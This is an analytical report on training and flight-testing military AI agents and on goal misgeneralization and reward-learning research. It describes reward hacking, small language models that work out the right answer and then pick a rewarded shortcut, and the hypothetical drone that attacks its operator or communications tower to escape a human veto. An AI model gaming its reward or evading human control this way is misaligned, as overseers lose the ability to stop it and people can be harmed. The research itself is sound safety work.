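The work began with the AlphaDogfight Trials, a DARPA contest in which eight teams trained agents to fight gun duels in simulated F-16s. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) reports that the winning agent, built by the small company Heron Systems, beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0. It owed much of its success to very accurate gun attacks from the front. Sandboxx's *AI wins flawless victory against human fighter pilot in DARPA dogfight* reports that human pilots said the agent's aggressive head-on passes would break the rules for training flights. The agent also had perfect information about both aircraft, which DeMay and colleagues call unrealistic.

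The runner-up, Lockheed Martin's team, published its reward in full. In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*, Pope, Ide and colleagues (2021) explain that an agent did damage when its nose pointed almost exactly at an opponent between 500 and 3,000 feet away. The damage per second was (3,000 − distance) ÷ 2,500, so closer shots did more damage. The team wrote a reward for each of three policies, with advice from fighter pilots, and trained a fourth policy to switch between them.

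One policy manoeuvred to get behind the opponent. Its position reward was about +1 when it pointed at the opponent from directly behind and about −1 when it pointed at the opponent from directly in front. The other two policies' position reward depended only on where the agent's nose pointed, so both positions scored the same, and these policies learned to attack head-on. Their rewards penalised being in the opponent's sights but not the risk of collision. Omitting that risk would be a serious mistake in a crewed fighter, but perhaps acceptable in a cheap drone.

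The combined agent also beat the F-16 pilot 5–0, but its results could unexpectedly depend on which graphics processor it ran on. Different processors running the same network on the same inputs produced outputs that differed by about a millionth. At 50 decisions a second, these differences sometimes grew large enough to turn a win into a loss. Pope and colleagues reduced the problem by cutting off the extra decimal places.

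Dan Javorsek, the Air Force officer who managed the programme, warned that Heron's agent might likewise have been exploiting "some weird digital artifact", according to The Next Web's *An AI just embarrassed the US Air Force in a virtual dogfight* (2020). More wins in simulation could not have ruled this out.

### The first flights

DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme (ACE) first flew its agents on the X-62A in December 2022. The Air Force Research Laboratory counted 12 flights that month, shared between ACE's dogfighting agents and another programme's agents for longer-range combat. All the opponents were simulated. DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) quotes the programme manager, Ryan Hefron, as saying that the team had no major problems but found "some differences compared to simulation-based results". DARPA didn't describe the differences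 or give their size, so it is unclear whether they were large enough to change the outcome of a fight.

In 2023 the agents flew against real F-16s with human pilots. According to *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024), the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles an hour, and the safety pilots never had to switch off the AI during a dogfight. The team also changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 flights. Some of these changes may have been to the aircraft's systems rather than the agents, but the software was clearly different by the end of the campaign.

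A human opponent can do things that no programmer anticipated, so these flights tested tactics better than the 2022 flights did. However, the agent didn't have to find the other aircraft with sensors, because that aircraft supplied its own data (Search, 2025, *Training Environment for High Performance Aircraft Reinforcement Learning*). The safe distance also limited the test. Under the 2020 scoring rule, a perfectly aimed head-on pass at constant speed does only 16 percent as much damage if it stops at 2,000 feet as it does if it continues to 500 feet. The flights therefore could not show whether the tactic that beat the human pilot in 2020 would work in a real aircraft.

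### Have Remy

A 2025 project called Have Remy studied the transfer from simulation more directly. Students at the US Air Force Test Pilot School worked with Skunk Works, Lockheed Martin's advanced development division, on agents that evade surface-to-air missiles.

Aspen Pflughoeft's account in Aerospace America, based on interviews with participants, describes how the team chose its agents. Lockheed Martin developed dozens of them and ran them through simplified missile attacks with randomized conditions. The best agents moved from low- to medium- and then high-fidelity simulations. At the highest level, students sat in a simulator cockpit and watched the manoeuvres they expected to see in the air. At least five agents reached the final stage, which consisted of about half a dozen flights over California in the autumn.

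On each flight, the crew took off manually, picked an agent and a scenario on a tablet, and pressed "go". The agent then flew the aircraft until it had dodged a simulated missile, been hit, or exceeded a safety limit. Autonomy Global's *Burning Down the Miracles* reports that the agents pulled just under 6 g, at the aircraft's limit, and that no pilot had to intervene.

Most of the manoeuvres were familiar, such as weaving or rolling upside down and pulling, but some were not. To turn left, a pilot normally banks left and pulls back on the stick. One agent instead banked right and pushed forward, so the wings forced the aircraft in the direction of its belly, to the left and downwards. James Wang, a flight test engineer on board, recalled floating out of his seat as the turn became a dive.

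Wang, the fighter pilot Young Wu and Lockheed Martin's Matthew Beard all judged that the method had successfully transferred the agents from simulation to real flight. They were not trying to show that the agents could evade every missile, and in some scenarios escape was impossible. Lockheed Martin's *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* (2026) claims "robust sim-to-real transfer" over more than 100 test points.

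Their judgement deserves some weight because they knew the simulated manoeuvres well and watched the agents repeat them at the limits of a real fighter. But all three took part in the project, and no technical report with measured differences seems to be public. Such a report would start each simulated run from the same position as a flight, then compare the paths, the forces on the aircraft and the missile's miss distance. Lockheed Martin probably has the data, since its engineers recreated the flown behaviour in simulation. The project also tested monitoring algorithms meant to characterise how well the agents reproduced their simulated performance in flight, but no results for these seem to be public either.

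The Aviationist was unsure whether Have Remy moved from training to flight once or repeated the cycle. Autonomy Global reported that the team updated the software almost overnight after each batch of flights, which suggests a repeated cycle. Such frequent updates are sensible engineering, but they make 100 test points weaker evidence about any one agent. If the points were split equally among five agents, an agent that succeeded in all 20 of its attempts could still have a true failure rate as high as 14 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level.

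### What randomization covers

Domain randomization is central to the claim that this method works. If ξ stands for a simulator's settings, such as the aircraft's weight, the wind and the delay in its controls, training looks for the policy π that maximizes

average over ξ of J(π, ξ)

where J is the expected return under those settings. The designers choose the range of each setting and how often each value occurs. Pope and colleagues had listed randomization among their next steps after the 2020 contest, so Have Remy filled a gap that Lockheed Martin's own researchers had identified.

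An agent can handle varied conditions by choosing manoeuvres that work in all of them, or by inferring the current conditions from the aircraft's response. Neither method is reliable when a simulator setting's true value lies outside the range used in training. If ten settings matter, and each range independently has a 90 percent chance of including the true value, the chance that all ten do is only about 35 percent. Wider ranges make this more likely, but they can also make the agent too cautious for the conditions it meets.

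The average can also hide failures. If a hard turn earns 10 points in 80 percent of conditions and loses 20 in the rest, it averages 4 points, and training will favor it over a gentler turn that always earns 3. An agent that can't tell which condition it is in will then make the hard turn every time and fail in one case out of five. Flight tests can reveal both problems, but only if the weather and the aircraft's loading on the test days produce the bad conditions.

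### A real aircraft and a simulated missile

Have Remy was a "live, virtual and constructive" test. The military uses this term for exercises that combine real equipment, people in simulators and computer-generated forces. The main advantage of such tests is safety, since nobody fires at the crew. They also let engineers test one part of a system at a time.

*Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning* (2026) describes flight tests with small aircraft. The researchers first had trouble intercepting a real moving target, and they could not tell whether the trained controller or the perception system was at fault. They then flew six engagements against a stationary virtual target and eight against a moving one. The aircraft behaved much as it had in simulation, so the controller had transferred. But training runs had ended at interception, whereas the real aircraft flew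 through the virtual target, and in three of the six flights against a stationary target it then manoeuvred aggressively to find it again.

Have Remy tested the agents in a real aircraft, with real air, control delays and engine response, but the missile was still simulated. In an invented example, an aircraft accelerates sideways at 6 g for the last second before impact, which moves it 29 metres from where it would have been. A missile that can accelerate at 20 g but takes 0.7 seconds to respond covers only 9 metres in the time left and misses by 20. If it responds in 0.4 seconds, it can cover 35 metres, enough to reach the aircraft. If the simulator's missile is the slow one and the enemy's is the fast one, a test flight can match the simulation perfectly and count as an escape, although the same manoeuvre would get the crew killed in war.

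Defense One's *Air Force test pilots used tactical AI to evade a missile* (2026) says that the onboard AI detected the missile, but the warning it responded to was also simulated. Real radar warning receivers sometimes report threats that don't exist (Search), and an agent that dives hard at every false alarm could endanger its own formation. The public accounts describe only manoeuvres, whereas real missile evasion also includes flares, chaff and jamming.

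In April 2026, an agent on the X-62A used live data from an infrared sensor to intercept a real aircraft, according to Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) and the Air Force's release (Kohler, *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with mission systems upgrades*). It made 27 intercepts of a T-38 training jet over eight flights. This is a clear advance on the ACE flights, where the agent received its opponent's data directly. Lockheed Martin did not describe how the T-38 manoeuvred, so the flights provide little evidence of how the agent would perform against an enemy who hides in cloud or releases decoys. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Edwards AFB upgrades X-62 VISTA into open autonomy testbed with live sensors* reports plans to add a radar, which would let testers check whether an agent still works when its sensors give conflicting data.

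### What is public about the rewards

Lockheed Martin's team wrote its 2020 reward by hand, and it is the only one that is public in full. Its designers showed recorded fights to a former pilot and an Air Force officer and adjusted the formulas until they liked the resulting behaviour. The reward therefore reflected expert judgement, but no algorithm estimated it from the experts' choices. The rewards used in the ACE flights and in Have Remy do not seem to be public. OJ Sanchez, the head of Skunk Works, said that pilots helped shape the Have Remy agent's training and behaviour, which could mean anything from suggesting scenarios to ranking flights. No public account describes a reward learned from people.

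The flights are therefore evidence that policies can transfer, but they leave open whether a learned reward would. The unfamiliar left turn is hard to interpret without knowing the reward. The turn may have been a real discovery, it may have exploited a weakness in the simulated missile, or the reward may have given no weight to the comfort of people, who tolerate negative g much less well than positive g. Engineers could test the second explanation by repeating the turn against many missile models and checking whether its advantage disappears. Discomfort would not matter in uncrewed aircraft, which Sanchez expects the same technology to fly.

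### Where live tests are enough

Missile evasion suits this approach well. The agent has to survive, stay within the aircraft's limits and avoid hitting the ground, and engineers can tell within seconds of a test whether it has succeeded. When a flight differs from the simulation, they can correct the simulator and fly again the next day. They can also randomize the missile's speed, agility and response time, and check those ranges against intelligence or trial firings at target drones. The agent doesn't need an exact model of the enemy's missile if it can evade a range of missiles that includes it. For a task this narrow, randomization and live testing may well be enough, and a reward learned from people might add little.

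*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes software for the X-62A that changes commands before they can take the aircraft past a safety limit. In the simplest version of this method, the maximum speed at which an aircraft may approach a limit is proportional to its distance from that limit. With a factor of 0.1 per second, an aircraft 1,000 feet above a minimum altitude may descend at up to 100 feet per second, and one 100 feet above it at up to 10 feet per second. The software passed all 14 of its flight tests in September 2024, including some in which pilots deliberately tried to break the limits. A human rather than an AI agent flew the aircraft in these tests, but the software applies the same limits regardless of why a command was given.

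The argument weakens when survival is only one of several aims. An escort that flees a missile may leave a convoy exposed, and the right choice depends on how much risk the escort should accept to protect the trucks. If the reward counts only the escort's survival, fleeing earns full marks in every randomized simulation and in any live test scored the same way. Live testing has the advantage that experienced pilots on board might object, but only if a test flight includes a convoy.

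Randomizing the reward doesn't solve this. In the earlier convoy example, w set the weight on protecting trucks relative to staying near the enemy. Suppose engineers add the bait to the simulator and draw w uniformly between 0 and 1 for each run, without telling the agent its value. Because the reward is a weighted sum, the agent's average score for any behaviour is the same as if w were always 0.5. At that value, chasing the bait scores higher than staying with the convoy, so the agent learns to chase. The agent can detect a headwind from how the aircraft flies and adjust, but it can't learn from flying how much a commander values a truck. Engineers could give the agent w before take-off, but someone would have to know the right value.

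## Goal misgeneralization in laboratory experiments, and what it would look like in a military system

The X-62A flights tested whether an agent's skills transfer from a simulator to a real aircraft, but hardly tested whether its goal does. In goal misgeneralization, an agent competently pursues a wrong goal even though its training reward was correct. The clearest evidence for this comes from simple computer games, because researchers know the true reward in these games and can build situations that expose a wrong goal.

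### The agent that ran past the coin

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a platform game for measuring how well agents cope with unfamiliar levels. A character starts at the far left and has to get past deadly obstacles to a single coin at the far right, which is the only source of reward. A program generates the levels, so designers can train an agent on as many different ones as they like.

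Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 levels and then moved the coin to random places the character could reach. The agents still avoided the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. During training, running to the end had earned the same reward as fetching the coin. The reward was correct throughout, with 10 points for the coin and nothing for anything else.

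An agent that ignores the coin will still run into it sometimes, so its success rate can be misleading. In *CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up study, a standard agent got the coin in 59 percent of the test levels, and a baseline agent got it in 55.5 percent. The small difference could reflect the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava rather than partial learning of the right goal. Langosco and colleagues also allowed for accidental contact by calculating how often an agent would touch an invisible coin.

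They also trained agents with the coin placed randomly in some levels. Moving it in 2 percent of training levels greatly reduced the failure, and moving it more often helped further. The original 100,000 levels had varied in layout and difficulty, but the coin was always at the end of the level.

Including a few training examples where the wrong goal fails doesn't always keep an agent from learning it. Langosco and colleagues trained agents in a maze game with a piece of cheese always in the top right corner, and the agents later went to that corner wherever the cheese was. The researchers then placed the cheese at random within a region around the corner. Agents kept relying on location until the region was quite large, even though going straight to the corner no longer always worked.

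An agent can also adopt a means as its goal. In another game, the agent earned rewards only for opening chests, each of which used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key made sense. When there were instead twice as many keys as chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of the keys it had collected, which were displayed in the corner of the screen.

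Shah and colleagues found a similar failure in an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in an order it didn't know. In training, a bot that knew the order accompanied the agent, and the agent learned to follow the bot. When the researchers substituted a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed that one too and was penalised repeatedly, even though it could observe the penalties and would have scored better by standing still.

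Short training episodes can also hide a wrong goal. Shah and colleagues trained an agent in 25-step games to collect apples while monsters chased it. Monsters were nearly always present, so picking up shields was usually wise. In 200-step games, the agent destroyed the monsters and then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. An agent trained on 100-step games had experienced the quiet period after the monsters were gone, and it behaved correctly. A combat simulator that ends each episode when the shooting stops would leave out a similar period.

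### Why training on the average can miss rare scenarios

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) defines these situations mathematically. A scenario is non-distinguishing if every policy that is best for the proxy goal is also best for the true goal. It is distinguishing if some policy that is best for the proxy falls short of the best possible true return by more than a chosen amount, C. In a proxy-distinguishing distribution shift, distinguishing scenarios make up a share α of training and a larger share β of actual use. The danger is greatest when α is close to 0 and β close to 1.

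The average cost of pursuing the proxy is

average cost = share of distinguishing scenarios × loss in each one

The evacuation aircraft from the start of the report learned to fly to smoke instead of to casualties. In this example, a mission scores 1 if the aircraft delivers the wounded and 0 if it doesn't. The casualties are away from the smoke in 1 percent of training scenarios but 90 percent of real missions, because soldiers have stopped marking their positions with smoke that the enemy can also see, and most of the remaining smoke comes from fires. The aircraft's average score therefore falls from 0.99 in training to 0.10 in operations. Testing it on a thousand new scenarios from the same simulator would again produce a score of about 0.99, so the test wouldn't reveal the problem.

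Training never finds a perfect policy, so engineers accept one that comes close. If they accept any policy within 0.02 of the best average score, the smoke-follower passes. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove more generally that when α is no larger than the accepted shortfall, at least one acceptable policy pursues the proxy perfectly in use and loses more than β × C there. The theorem doesn't establish that training will find this policy; whether it does depends on which goal is easier to learn.

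Their remedy is to train against the worst mix of scenarios instead of a fixed one. A second program, the adversary, looks for scenarios in which the current policy has high regret, and the policy trains on those. The objective, called minimax expected regret, is to find the policy π that minimizes

maximum over scenario mixes Λ of regret(π, Λ)

The adversary would choose only scenarios with casualties away from the smoke when facing the smoke-follower. The policy's regret would rise from 0.01 to 1, and the policy would no longer be acceptable. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that any policy within 0.02 of the best on this measure loses at most 0.02 in use, whatever the value of β. The guarantee covers only scenarios that the simulator can produce.

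The adversary looks for missions with high regret instead of low scores because some missions are hopeless. If every casualty has died before take-off, the mission scores 0 whatever the aircraft does, and practising it teaches nothing. An adversary that looked for low scores could fill the training with such missions. These missions have a regret of 0, because no policy could have done better.

One practical method keeps a store of difficult scenarios. Suppose the simulator generates 1,000 scenarios at a time, of which 10 are distinguishing, and the store holds 100. The program runs the current policy on each new scenario, estimates the policy's regret and stores the scenarios where regret is highest. If the smoke-follower handles all the other scenarios perfectly, ten batches will fill the store with distinguishing scenarios. Training draws only on the store, so the share of distinguishing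 scenarios in training rises from 1 to 100 percent. A real agent also makes mistakes in ordinary scenarios, so the increase would be smaller.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested this in three maze games, with distinguishing levels making up between one in 100,000 and one in ten of the training levels. With ordinary domain randomization, agents in two of the games learned the wrong goal unless about 10 percent of levels were distinguishing. In the third game, 1 percent was enough. The 2 percent that worked in CoinRun therefore can't be relied on in general. In a maze where the cheese was usually in one corner, agents trained with any of the regret-based methods learned the right goal at 1 percent, and some of these methods worked at much lower shares. The most advanced method was robust in all three games, even at one in 100,000.

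That last result depended on knowing the best possible score for each level, which a program can calculate for a small maze but nobody can calculate for a battle. The more practical estimate of regret is the agent's best score so far in a scenario minus its recent average. If the smoke-follower has never rescued the casualties in a scenario, its best score and recent average are both 0, so the estimated regret is 0 while the true regret is 1, and the program would discard the scenario most needed for training.

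Something like this happened in the game with keys and chests, where agents rarely achieved a high score in a distinguishing level by chance. The more flexible of the two regret-based methods did worse in that game than ordinary domain randomization when it used the practical estimate of regret.

The adversary also can't select scenarios that don't exist. One method partly overcomes this by making random edits to stored scenarios. When the edits could create distinguishing levels, the method could prevent the failure even if the original training set had none. For the evacuation aircraft, moving casualties at random would be enough, even if the programmer didn't suspect that smoke was a problem.

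Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the reward reliably distinguishes scenarios, which is harder to justify for a learned reward. If judges never ranked a mission with casualties away from the smoke, the learned reward may be ambiguous for such missions, as in the convoy escort example. The adversary would then train the policy thoroughly on scenarios with the wrong scores. Their main theorem also assumes that the policy can observe which scenario it is in. If smoke and dust hide the casualties completely, some regret is unavoidable and the guarantee weakens.

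### Predicting which goal an agent learns

If engineers could predict which proxy an agent would learn, they would know which scenarios to add. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied this problem with agents that learned to reach a coloured shape, such as a red cross, in a maze. Some agents then trained on a second object. The researchers placed each agent in mazes with two objects, at least one of them new to it, and recorded which it reached first. They tested 298 agents on 276 pairs of objects, with 100 runs for each pair.

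Shape generally influenced the agents' choices more than colour did. Crosses had the strongest effect and black the weakest. An agent that trained on one object and then another still tended to pursue objects that resembled the first. When both objects shared a feature, such as being red, that feature had more influence on the agent's choices and the agent learned less about the new feature.

Brown and Young built a simple model of these effects. It gives each object a value, and the agent is more likely to choose the object with the higher value, as in the Bradley–Terry model. If an agent starts with no preferences and trains fully on one object, the value of any other object is

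value of other object = value of trained object × S(other, trained) ÷ S(trained, trained)

where S measures how similar the network treats two objects as being. It is the sum of the fitted similarities between each feature of one object and each feature of the other. For an agent trained on a red cross, the published figures give an S of 12.57 for the red cross with itself, 7.87 for a blue cross and 3.10 for a red ring. The blue cross therefore has about 63 percent of the trained object's value and the red ring about 25 percent. If the designers had meant "go to red things", the model would warn them that the agent was likely to go to crosses instead.

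The model has only 57 fitted parameters for all 298 agents. When Brown and Young fitted it to agents trained in one stage, it also did well at predicting the choices of agents trained in two. A version that ignored the order of training did nearly as well as the full model, so order seems to matter less than which objects an agent trained on.

These results suggest two risks for a military system. A network trained on thermal images may learn to recognise a hot engine more easily than hostile behaviour, and a drone first trained to destroy vehicles may keep part of that goal after it is retrained to protect a convoy. Both risks are extrapolated from a toy maze. Brown and Young used one type of network and one training algorithm, and trained each agent only once. Engineers would also have to estimate new similarities for their own sensors, probably by training many test agents.

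The effects of training are harder to predict in large language models. In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) trained models to show one trait, such as cooperation, and measured the effect on 23 others. Teaching cooperation by example made the models more willing to comply with harmful requests. Forecasts by Claude Opus 5.5, a leading language model, had a rank correlation of only about 0.35 with the actual changes. The results of the same training on other models were the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.71. For a large military system, training and testing a cheaper, similar model may therefore be more informative than asking experts or another AI what will happen.

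### Three constructed military examples

None of the military systems described so far is a confirmed case of goal misgeneralization. AGAMOTTO's squad scored well without fighting, so its reward was at fault. The X-62A agents' rewards are unpublished, so an outsider can't tell whether a strange manoeuvre served the wrong goal. Real cases could go unrecognized for the same reason. The three pairs of goals below are hypothetical examples of what such a case would involve.

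| Intended goal | Proxy goal | Why they match in training | Distinguishing scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop an attack on a base | Destroy the attackers | Simulated attackers fight to the death | The attackers surrender |
| Bring supplies to a unit | Fly to the unit's last reported position | Simulated units stay where they are | The unit has moved |
| Protect a crewed aircraft | Copy its course | The simulated pilot always flies a safe course | False navigation signals mislead the pilot |

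In the first example, suppose the reward is 1 if the attack ends without harm to the base or to anyone who has surrendered, and 0 otherwise. This reward is correct, and a drone that destroys every attacker earns 1 in every training run. When real attackers drop their weapons and raise their hands, the drone keeps firing accurately and earns 0. Killing them would also be unlawful, because the law of war protects people who have surrendered.

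If surrenders occur in 1 percent of training attacks and 90 percent of real ones, as might happen when a besieged army collapses, the proxy's average penalty again rises from 0.01 to 0.90. If they occur in only 5 percent of real attacks, the average penalty is 0.05, which could look tolerable in a report even though the drone would still fire on everyone who surrendered to it.

Regret-based training could help here if the simulator allowed soldiers to surrender and the reward counted it correctly. The drone would also need to have held its fire at least once in the scenario, because the practical estimate of regret uses the best score on record, which would otherwise be 0. However, a programmer who adds surrender to a simulator already knows that it matters, so the method is more valuable for finding scenarios that nobody thought of.

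The supply drone is the easiest of the three to fix because its proxy is a location, like the corner of the maze, and a simulator can easily move units around. Without that fix, the drone would fly well and release its load accurately, but over an empty field or over enemy soldiers who had taken the position. Pilots and ground crews would probably notice the error after the first few flights.

The aircraft that copies its leader resembles the agent that followed the misleading bot. An enemy who discovered the aircraft's proxy could draw several aircraft off course by misleading one pilot. The enemy would have reason to keep doing so, which could push β towards 1.

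### The rogue drone story

The best-known story about a military AI pursuing the wrong goal is hypothetical and does not describe goal misgeneralization. Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told it at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London in May 2023, according to DefenseScoop's *What the Pentagon can learn from the saga*. The society's summary, which Willison (2023) quotes, presented it as a simulated test in which a drone had to destroy surface-to-air missile sites and a human gave the final permission for each strike. Training had "reinforced" that destroying the sites was the preferred option, so the drone attacked the operator who sometimes refused permission.

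In the rest of the story, quoted in Jalopnik's *Colonel "Misspoke", AI Drone Didn't Actually 'Kill' A Human Operator*, the trainers took points away for killing the operator, and the drone began destroying the communication tower that the operator used to stop it.

On 2 June, the society added a notice that Hamilton "mis-spoke" and that the simulation was a thought experiment from outside the military, according to Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators*. Hamilton said, "We've never run that experiment." An Air Force spokesperson also denied that the service had run any such simulation, according to Task & Purpose's *Air Force said AI drone killed its human operator in a simulation* (2023). The story is therefore not evidence of how any military system has behaved.

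The drone scenario is a thought experiment that illustrates reward misspecification. Suppose the drone earns 10 points for each site it destroys, and the operator forbids strikes on three of ten sites. A drone that obeys earns 70 points, while one that kills the operator first can earn 100. If the drone loses 50 points for killing the operator, that option earns at most 50, but the drone can still earn 100 by destroying the communications tower. In both versions, the drone takes the highest-scoring option, much as EURISKO did when it sank its own ships.

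A small change would make the story an example of goal misgeneralization. Suppose the reward had subtracted 20 points for each forbidden strike, but the simulated operators had always given permission. The drone could then have learned to destroy sites without learning to obey. The first refusal would be the distinguishing scenario. The reward would correctly give the forbidden strike a low score, so the trainers would have to add refusals to the simulation rather than change the reward.

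### Telling a wrong goal from incompetence

A sceptic could say that all these agents were just incompetent. Perhaps the CoinRun agent learned to run right and jump but never learned to recognize a coin away from the wall. Calling this a goal might then make an ordinary failure sound more purposeful than it was. The same doubt applies to the drone at the base, which might fire on surrendering soldiers because it can't tell raised hands from raised weapons.

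Langosco and colleagues partly answer this by counting a run as a capability failure if the agent died or got stuck, and as goal misgeneralization if it missed the coin but reached the end. In their slides, changing the image contrast is an example of a capability failure, because it corrupts what the agent sees. The agent that ran past the coin still crossed difficult levels.

They also tested their formal definition, which compares the probability that a behavior came from a goal-directed agent with the probability that it came from a mechanism with no aim. On a 20-by-20 grid, a path that led efficiently to the goal's old position had a 99.99 percent probability of coming from a goal-directed agent. For a path that wandered at random unless it met a memorized route, the probability was 7 percent. The test separated the two failures, but the researchers had scripted these paths themselves,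 and the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

Brown and Young found broader evidence that their agents behaved consistently. For each agent, they used three-quarters of its choices to give every object a single score, then used the scores to predict the remaining choices. In about 90 percent of pairs of objects, they correctly predicted which one the agent chose more often. Agents that had merely broken down in unfamiliar mazes would have been much less predictable.

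Direction and consistency still don't show that an agent could have done the intended task. Shah and colleagues' further-tuning criterion tests for that ability. For the drone at the base, engineers could add a small number of surrender scenarios and continue training. If the drone soon held its fire, it could probably already recognize surrender, and its earlier failure would count as goal misgeneralization. If it needed about as much training as a new system, the failure would be one of capability, and better cameras or more images of surrendering soldiers might help.

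*Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar, 2026) reports more direct evidence from small language models. The researchers trained the models on multiple-choice mathematics problems in which the right answer was always option A, so choosing A and solving the problem earned the same reward. They then shuffled the options. One 8-billion-parameter model chose A 94 percent of the time and answered 31 percent of the problems correctly, whereas the same model trained on shuffled options answered 82 percent correctly.

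Some models worked out the correct answer in their written reasoning and then chose A anyway. A second AI judged that one 3-billion-parameter model did this on 66 percent of problems. A stricter check, which only compared the final number in the reasoning with the correct answer, put the figure at 19 percent. The size of the effect is therefore uncertain, but even the lower figure shows failures that a lack of mathematical ability can't explain. Some larger models kept solving the problems instead of taking the shortcut.

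Even when evidence suggests that an agent has learned the wrong goal, it can be hard to identify that goal. The CoinRun agents might have learned to move right or to reach the wall at the end, since both fit their behaviour. When Langosco and colleagues made the wall passable, the agent ran through it in all 114 trials in which it reached the wall. Yet the part of the program that estimates future reward produced its highest estimates just before the wall. Engineers who examined only those estimates would have expected the agent to stop there.

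A short period of retraining can also give false reassurance. Mishra and colleagues trained their models for 200 more steps with the answer options shuffled. The 3-billion-parameter model almost completely stopped contradicting its own reasoning, but other models recovered only partly. Two of the three versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter model still chose A on about 84 percent of 50 questions from other subjects, such as biology and logic. A drone that had learned to spare surrendering soldiers in one simulated village would therefore need further tests in different places, with different signs of surrender.

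## Correcting a learned reward for unfamiliar conditions

Minimax-regret training and domain randomization train a policy on a wider range of scenarios, but both rely on a reward that scores those scenarios correctly. A reward learned from people's examples may score them incorrectly. Researchers have tried several ways to correct such rewards for new conditions, mostly with household robots, language models and simple maps, and once with simulated aircraft.

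### Accurate rewards that produce bad behaviour

In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022), Tien, He and colleagues show the kind of error in a learned reward that a correction has to fix. They generated runs of varying quality on simulated robot tasks with a known true reward, and used that reward to label the better run in each of 52,326 pairs. They then trained a neural network on these labels to learn a reward, and trained a policy on the learned reward.

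| Task | Learned reward ranks new pairs correctly | Success after training on learned reward | Success after training on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 96.6% | 10% | 82.7% |
| Feed a patient | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99% |
| Scratch an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97% |

The learned reward scored these policies higher than policies that did the task well, so bad training alone does not explain their failure. The learned reward was wrong by the test at the start of the report.

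In almost all the feeding runs, the spoon approached the mouth from the front, so moving backwards was correlated with getting closer to the mouth. The network learned to reward the backward movement instead of the reduction in distance. The trained robot carried the spoon towards the back of the patient's head, and its score kept rising. In the reaching task, fast joint movement was slightly correlated with good runs, so the arm folded up and spun.

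This is causal confusion, in which a system relies on something that accompanies success without causing it. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) calls it reward confusion when it happens during reward learning and compares it to the CoinRun agents that ran past the coin.

More accurate rewards did not always produce better policies. Some rewards that Tien and colleagues trained on noisy preferences ranked 99.5 percent of validation pairs correctly but led to worse policies than rewards that ranked 98.5 percent correctly. Removing irrelevant inputs, such as joint speeds, greatly improved performance on the reaching task. It did not help with feeding, because the misleading input was the spoon's position, which the reward needed.

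Missing inputs also caused failures. When the network could not observe the food, the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food, and its success rate fell from 97 to 4 percent. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99 percent of the time with the same limited view, so the robot could do the task without the missing information, but the network needed it to learn what the task was. A reward learned from Ukrainian drone footage could fail for the same reason, because the footage leaves out the crew's orders.

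### How GIFT replaces unfamiliar objects

*GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) addresses the narrower problem of new objects. Suppose a person shows a robot arm how to pack a paintbrush for an art class, and the next class needs modelling clay. A reward trained to favour paintbrushes has no sensible score for clay. Software that compares pictures might match the paintbrush to a dish scrubber, and software that compares names might match it to a toothbrush. Clay is similar to the paintbrush because the person is packing the bag for an art class.

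GIFT uses a language model to infer that reason from the demonstrations, so the person never has to state it. The method has five steps.

1. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning estimates a reward from the demonstrations, using features such as the arm's distance from each object.
2. The language model (GPT-4o in the experiments) receives the demonstrations along with runs that the person did not prefer, such as the shortest path in the same scene. Both are in text, as lists of feature values with descriptions. The model proposes three motives that would explain the difference, in order of likelihood.
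3. A second request asks the model which property unites the relevant objects. It answers with a short question, such as "is this a fruit?"
4. When the robot meets a new scene, the model matches each new object to one from training that plays the same role, or labels it a "distractor".
5. The original reward scores the scene as if the substitutions were real, so moving the clay into the bag earns what moving the paintbrush would have earned.

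If ξ is a planned movement in the new scene, ω the inferred intent and f the substitution, then

new score of ξ = R( f(ξ, ω) )

where R is the reward from step 1. Nothing in R changes, and the robot needs no retraining.

Amin and colleagues tested this on four tabletop tasks with more than 50 objects. The robot had to keep drinks away from things that water would damage, sweep paper away from a spill, pack a backpack, and store things in a drawer. The backpack and drawer tasks each had two versions with different intents, such as storing valuables or electronics. They compared it with methods that matched objects by appearance, by the wording of their descriptions, or by asking the same language model without giving it an intent.

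The main measure was how often the adjusted reward picked the better of two movements. GIFT was 20 percent better than the next-best method on the backpack and drawer tasks and 7 percent better on the other two. The most informative comparison is with the same model without the intent, because it separates the value of the intent from that of the model's general knowledge. Without the intent, the model often classed relevant objects as irrelevant. Matching by appearance or wording still produced many errors on deliberately confusing objects, even when the researchers used the test answers to choose the best similarity cut-off.

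On a physical arm, GIFT also ranked packing the clay and storing an iPhone highest, though neither had appeared in training. But in this test the researchers only scored a few candidate movements and did not train a policy to maximize the score. The rewards of Tien and colleagues failed under that kind of training, although they too had been very good at picking the better of two runs.

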